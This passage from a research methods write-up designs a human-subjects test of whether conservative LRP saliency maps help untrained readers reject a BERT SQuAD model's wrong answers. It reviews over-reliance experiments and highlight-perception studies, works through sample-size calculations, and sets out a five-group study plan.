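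The second comparison works only if the map also marks the answer. The Genghis Khan map did not, so anyone who saw it instead of the answer-only display gained relevance marks but lost the pointer to the answer, and the effects of these two changes could cancel out. Every display should mark the answer the same way and use a second colour for anything else it highlights.

A good shuffle moves each run of adjacent marked words to a random place in the passage, choosing words of similar length. Fifteen words drawn individually at random would look more scattered than a real map and would include many words like "of". A second, stricter shuffle could keep the number of marked words in each sentence and change only which words they are. If readers do as well with this shuffle as with the real map, and better with either than with plain text, the useful information was which sentences to read.

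The human highlights should support the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong. Researchers can collect them by showing the answer to a separate group of people and asking which words support it.

To claim that people and AI work better together, a study also needs a group that works without the AI. In the meals experiment, people without the AI made the correct decision 46% of the time, compared with 68% for those with advice alone and 74% for those with advice and explanations. The explanations helped, but the AI was right 75% of the time, so people who saw them did no better on average than if they had followed every recommendation.

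### Wrong answers, and maps that don't fit them

A study should state how many of the answers are wrong and report two rates: A, the share of right answers that people accept, and R, the share of wrong ones that they reject. If a share e of the answers is wrong, then

accuracy = (1 − e) × A + e × R

With both rates, a reader can estimate accuracy for any error rate. The overall rates from 2024 (A = 94.7%, R = 52.0%) give 73.3% accuracy when half the answers are wrong and would give 92.5% when one in twenty is wrong. This estimate assumes that people behave the same at both error rates, which is less likely the further apart the rates are. Making a quarter of the answers wrong is a reasonable compromise for a test. At 5%, someone who judges 20 answers sees only one wrong answer, while at 50% the AI is so poor that people may stop taking it seriously.

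The two rates also separate discernment from willingness to accept. Suppose a map raises acceptance of right answers from 94.7% to 97% and of wrong ones from 48% to 60%. With half the answers wrong, accuracy falls from 73.3% to 68.5%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for yes-or-no judgements, measures discernment as

d′ = z(right answers accepted) − z(wrong answers accepted)

where z turns a share into the matching point on the standard normal curve. Here d′ only moves from 1.66 to 1.63. People can tell right from wrong about as well as before, but they have become readier to say yes.

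Varying both map quality and answer correctness can show whether a map informs people or only persuades them. Some people see real maps and others see shuffled ones, and both groups judge right and wrong answers. Compared with shuffled maps, informative maps should lead people to reject more wrong answers without accepting fewer right ones. Maps that only persuade would lead people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. Human highlights are a useful third condition because they are plausible but need not be faithful to the model.

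*Don't Be Fooled* (2025), an experiment with 160 people, supports including incorrect explanations of correct answers in the test. Such explanations made people and AI perform worse together. They also left people with flawed strategies afterwards, which counting only accepted answers would not reveal.

### Recent experiments on over-reliance

Recent experiments mostly concern explanations in words, which seem to persuade people more than highlights do. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) compared several formats with 283 participants, who predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw advice from an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases, and then made a final choice. One group saw the entries in the student's data table highlighted by importance, which is a saliency map of a table. Others saw the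 same kind of information as a bar chart or text, or received the advice without an explanation.

When the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, text explanations multiplied the odds of switching to its answer by 6.5 and bar charts by 4.9, compared with advice alone. Highlighting multiplied them by 1.5, with a 95% range from 0.6 to 3.4, so it may have had no effect. The text and bar-chart groups were tested in a later round, with a different AI, so the format may not explain the whole gap. Across all groups, participants switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and they were wrong, and 34% of the time when the AI was wrong and they were right.

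Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of the participants shown that explanation missed the instruction. The AI had agreed with their first choice each time, so they had little reason to read on. The analysis of any test of maps should include people who ignore the map, because a map that people ignore doesn't help them.

A larger experiment did test a saliency map of a neural network. Xuhai Xu and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. According to TechFeed, 623 lay people judged whether images showed melanoma or a harmless mole, and the explanations tested included Grad-CAM, a heatmap method for image networks. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that every kind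 of explanation raised lay people's accuracy, largely because they deferred to the AI. A heatmap can therefore raise average accuracy without helping people spot the AI's errors.

The text explanations, which a language model wrote, had the strongest effect, and doctors were harder to influence than lay people. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that the text explanations raised lay accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right. When it was wrong, lay accuracy fell by 21.1%, compared with 14.6% for people who saw only the AI's answer. If these are percentage points, text explanations raise average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 61% of the time, and lower it otherwise.

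*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes an experiment with 228 evaluators of innovation proposals. AI recommendations alone improved their decisions. Adding a written rationale made the evaluators follow the AI more often but did not improve their decisions, partly because they accepted mistaken advice to reject good proposals.

None of these experiments tested conservative LRP. They give good reason to expect that explanations can make people defer more to a model, but the strongest evidence is for explanations in fluent text, and an LRP map only highlights scattered words without presenting an argument.

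The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. A test of saliency maps should therefore make rejecting an answer as easy as accepting it, without requiring participants to supply the right answer when they reject one.

### How people read highlighted words

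Even a faithful map can give readers the wrong impression of which words matter. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 people 150 short review sentences each, with words shaded in random strengths of red. For each sentence, they asked people to rate one word's importance to the model from 1 to 7. The shading had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, as it should. But people also rated longer words as more important than shorter ones with the same shading, up to a length of about eight letters. This is probably because longer words have a larger coloured area.

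Ratings also rose over the course of the session, fell in longer sentences and were higher for emotionally strong words. The last effect suggests that people partly reported what they themselves found important. Schuff and colleagues found the word-length effect again with German sentences and with integrated gradients scores instead of random ones.

Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, showed that a word's neighbours also affect how important it seems to readers. In a phrase like "New York", strong shading on "New" can make a moderately shaded "York" seem more important. When the neighbours are unrelated, a word seems less important beside a strongly shaded one. These results came from random scores. With scores from a real model, the influence within phrases came from the word on the right instead of the left,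 so it is safer to rely on the general finding that neighbours matter than on the exact pattern.

Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies. Replacing the shading with a bar for each word removed the word-length effect, since every word gets the same space. Adjusting the colours to counteract the predicted errors removed the drift over the session but replaced the word-length distortion with a different one. Neither remedy fixed most of the other effects. Showing one score per phrase might reduce the influence of neighbours, but neither study tried this.

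Bar charts are a better choice than highlighting for a test of saliency maps, but they may also influence people more. In the student experiment, participants switched to the AI's answer far more often when shown bar charts than when shown highlighting. People may both read bar charts more accurately and find them more convincing.

The amount of highlighting should be equal across conditions. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, found that people more readily accept an image map that covers too much of an object than one that covers too little. All three studies asked people about the maps, not the model's answers, so nobody knows how much these distortions affect decisions.

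### How many people

Suppose the true rates of correct judgements match the 2024 results, with p₁ = 0.725 for conservative LRP and p₂ = 0.792 for no map. A study needs enough judgements to have a good chance of detecting the gap. The usual target for this chance, called power, is 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap. The number of independent judgements per condition is then

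n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The first bracket contains the normal-curve values for the 5% risk and the 80% power. With unrounded rates, the result is about 643.

If each person makes m judgements and any two of that person's judgements have a correlation of ρ, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For eight judgements per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.7, so each condition needs 643 × 1.7 / 8, or about 137 people. On the same assumptions, the 2024 experiment, with 15 people in each of these groups, had about a 15% chance of detecting a gap of this size.

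The correlation of 0.1 is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Correlation within a person | People per condition, 8 judgements each | People per condition, 16 judgements each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 41 |
| 0.1 | 137 | 101 |
| 0.25 | 222 | 191 |

In the student experiment, the correlation for decision times works out to about 0.25. The correlation for accuracy may differ, so a pilot study should measure it.

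It also helps to focus on wrong answers, because people already accept about 95% of right ones and a map can hardly improve on that. If half the answers are wrong, a map would have to raise the rejection rate for wrong answers by about 13 points to raise overall accuracy by 6.7 points. The 2024 group without a map rejected an estimated 64% of wrong answers, though this figure is rough. From that baseline, a study could detect a 13-point increase with about 60 people per condition, each judging four wrong answers.

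Adding participants can't make up for having too few questions. Suppose the effect of a map varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With eight questions, this variation alone gives the average effect a standard error of 20/√8, or about 7 points, however many people take part. With 120 questions, the standard error from this variation is 1.8 points.

A study would need about 3,200 people per condition to detect a difference of 0.07 standard deviations, the average in the meta-analysis that Pafla and colleagues cite. Effects that small are impractical to detect, so anyone planning a test should decide in advance how small a benefit would still be worth having.

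### A decisive test of conservative LRP

The study should test whether a conservative LRP map helps untrained readers reject more wrong answers than marking only the answer does, without making them reject more right ones. Because the map takes up space and attention, a benefit of 10 percentage points seems a sensible minimum.

1. **Questions.** Use BERT-large and SQuAD again, so that the results are comparable with those of 2024. Join neighbouring paragraphs into passages of about 300 words, which fit within BERT's limit of 512 tokens, and run the model on the joined text. Remove faulty questions, then draw 120 right and 120 wrong answers at random.
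2. **Maps.** Explain the answer that the model predicted and run the sum check. Fix the number of marked words in advance, and show their relevance as bars of equal width. Then blank out the marked words and see whether the answer's score falls more than it does for the shuffled words. If it doesn't, the maps aren't ready for a human test.
3. **Groups.** Assign 210 people to each of five displays: plain passage, answer marked, answer plus conservative LRP, answer plus shuffled map, and answer plus human highlights.
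4. **Task.** Each person judges 12 right and 4 wrong answers in random order, knowing that the AI makes mistakes. Accepting and rejecting take one click each, and every correct judgement earns £0.10. All five groups rate their trust in the AI once, at the end.
5. **Analysis.** Publish the plan before collecting data. Keep everyone who finishes, including those who ignored the map, and allow for differences between people and between questions.

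The two main comparisons are between conservative LRP and the answer-only display, and between conservative LRP and the shuffled map, both on wrong answers. Splitting the 5% false-positive risk between them raises the first bracket of the formula to (2.241 + 0.842)². Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% then takes 428 judgements per group, or 139 people per group if each person judges four wrong answers and the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.1. Allowing for a 20-point variation between questions increases this to about 204 people, rounded up to 210 in the plan. Each wrong answer then gets seven judgements in every group.

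Paying the 1,050 participants £9 an hour for half an hour each would cost £4,725, plus at most £1,680 in bonuses and whatever the recruitment site charges. A pilot should first check the 60% starting rate, the correlation and the time needed.

| Wrong answers rejected, against answer only | Wrong answers rejected, against shuffled map | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| more | more | the relevance scores help |
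| more | about the same | extra marks help, whichever words they fall on |
| about the same | more | shuffled marks do harm, which the real map avoids |
| about the same | about the same | no benefit large enough to matter |

A result counts as "about the same" only if the range of plausible differences excludes 10 points; a non-significant result alone is not enough. With this many people, an observed difference of zero would have a range of about 7 points either way. The first row counts as a benefit only if acceptance of right answers does not fall by more than about 3 points. A larger drop may mean that the map only made people more suspicious of every answer.
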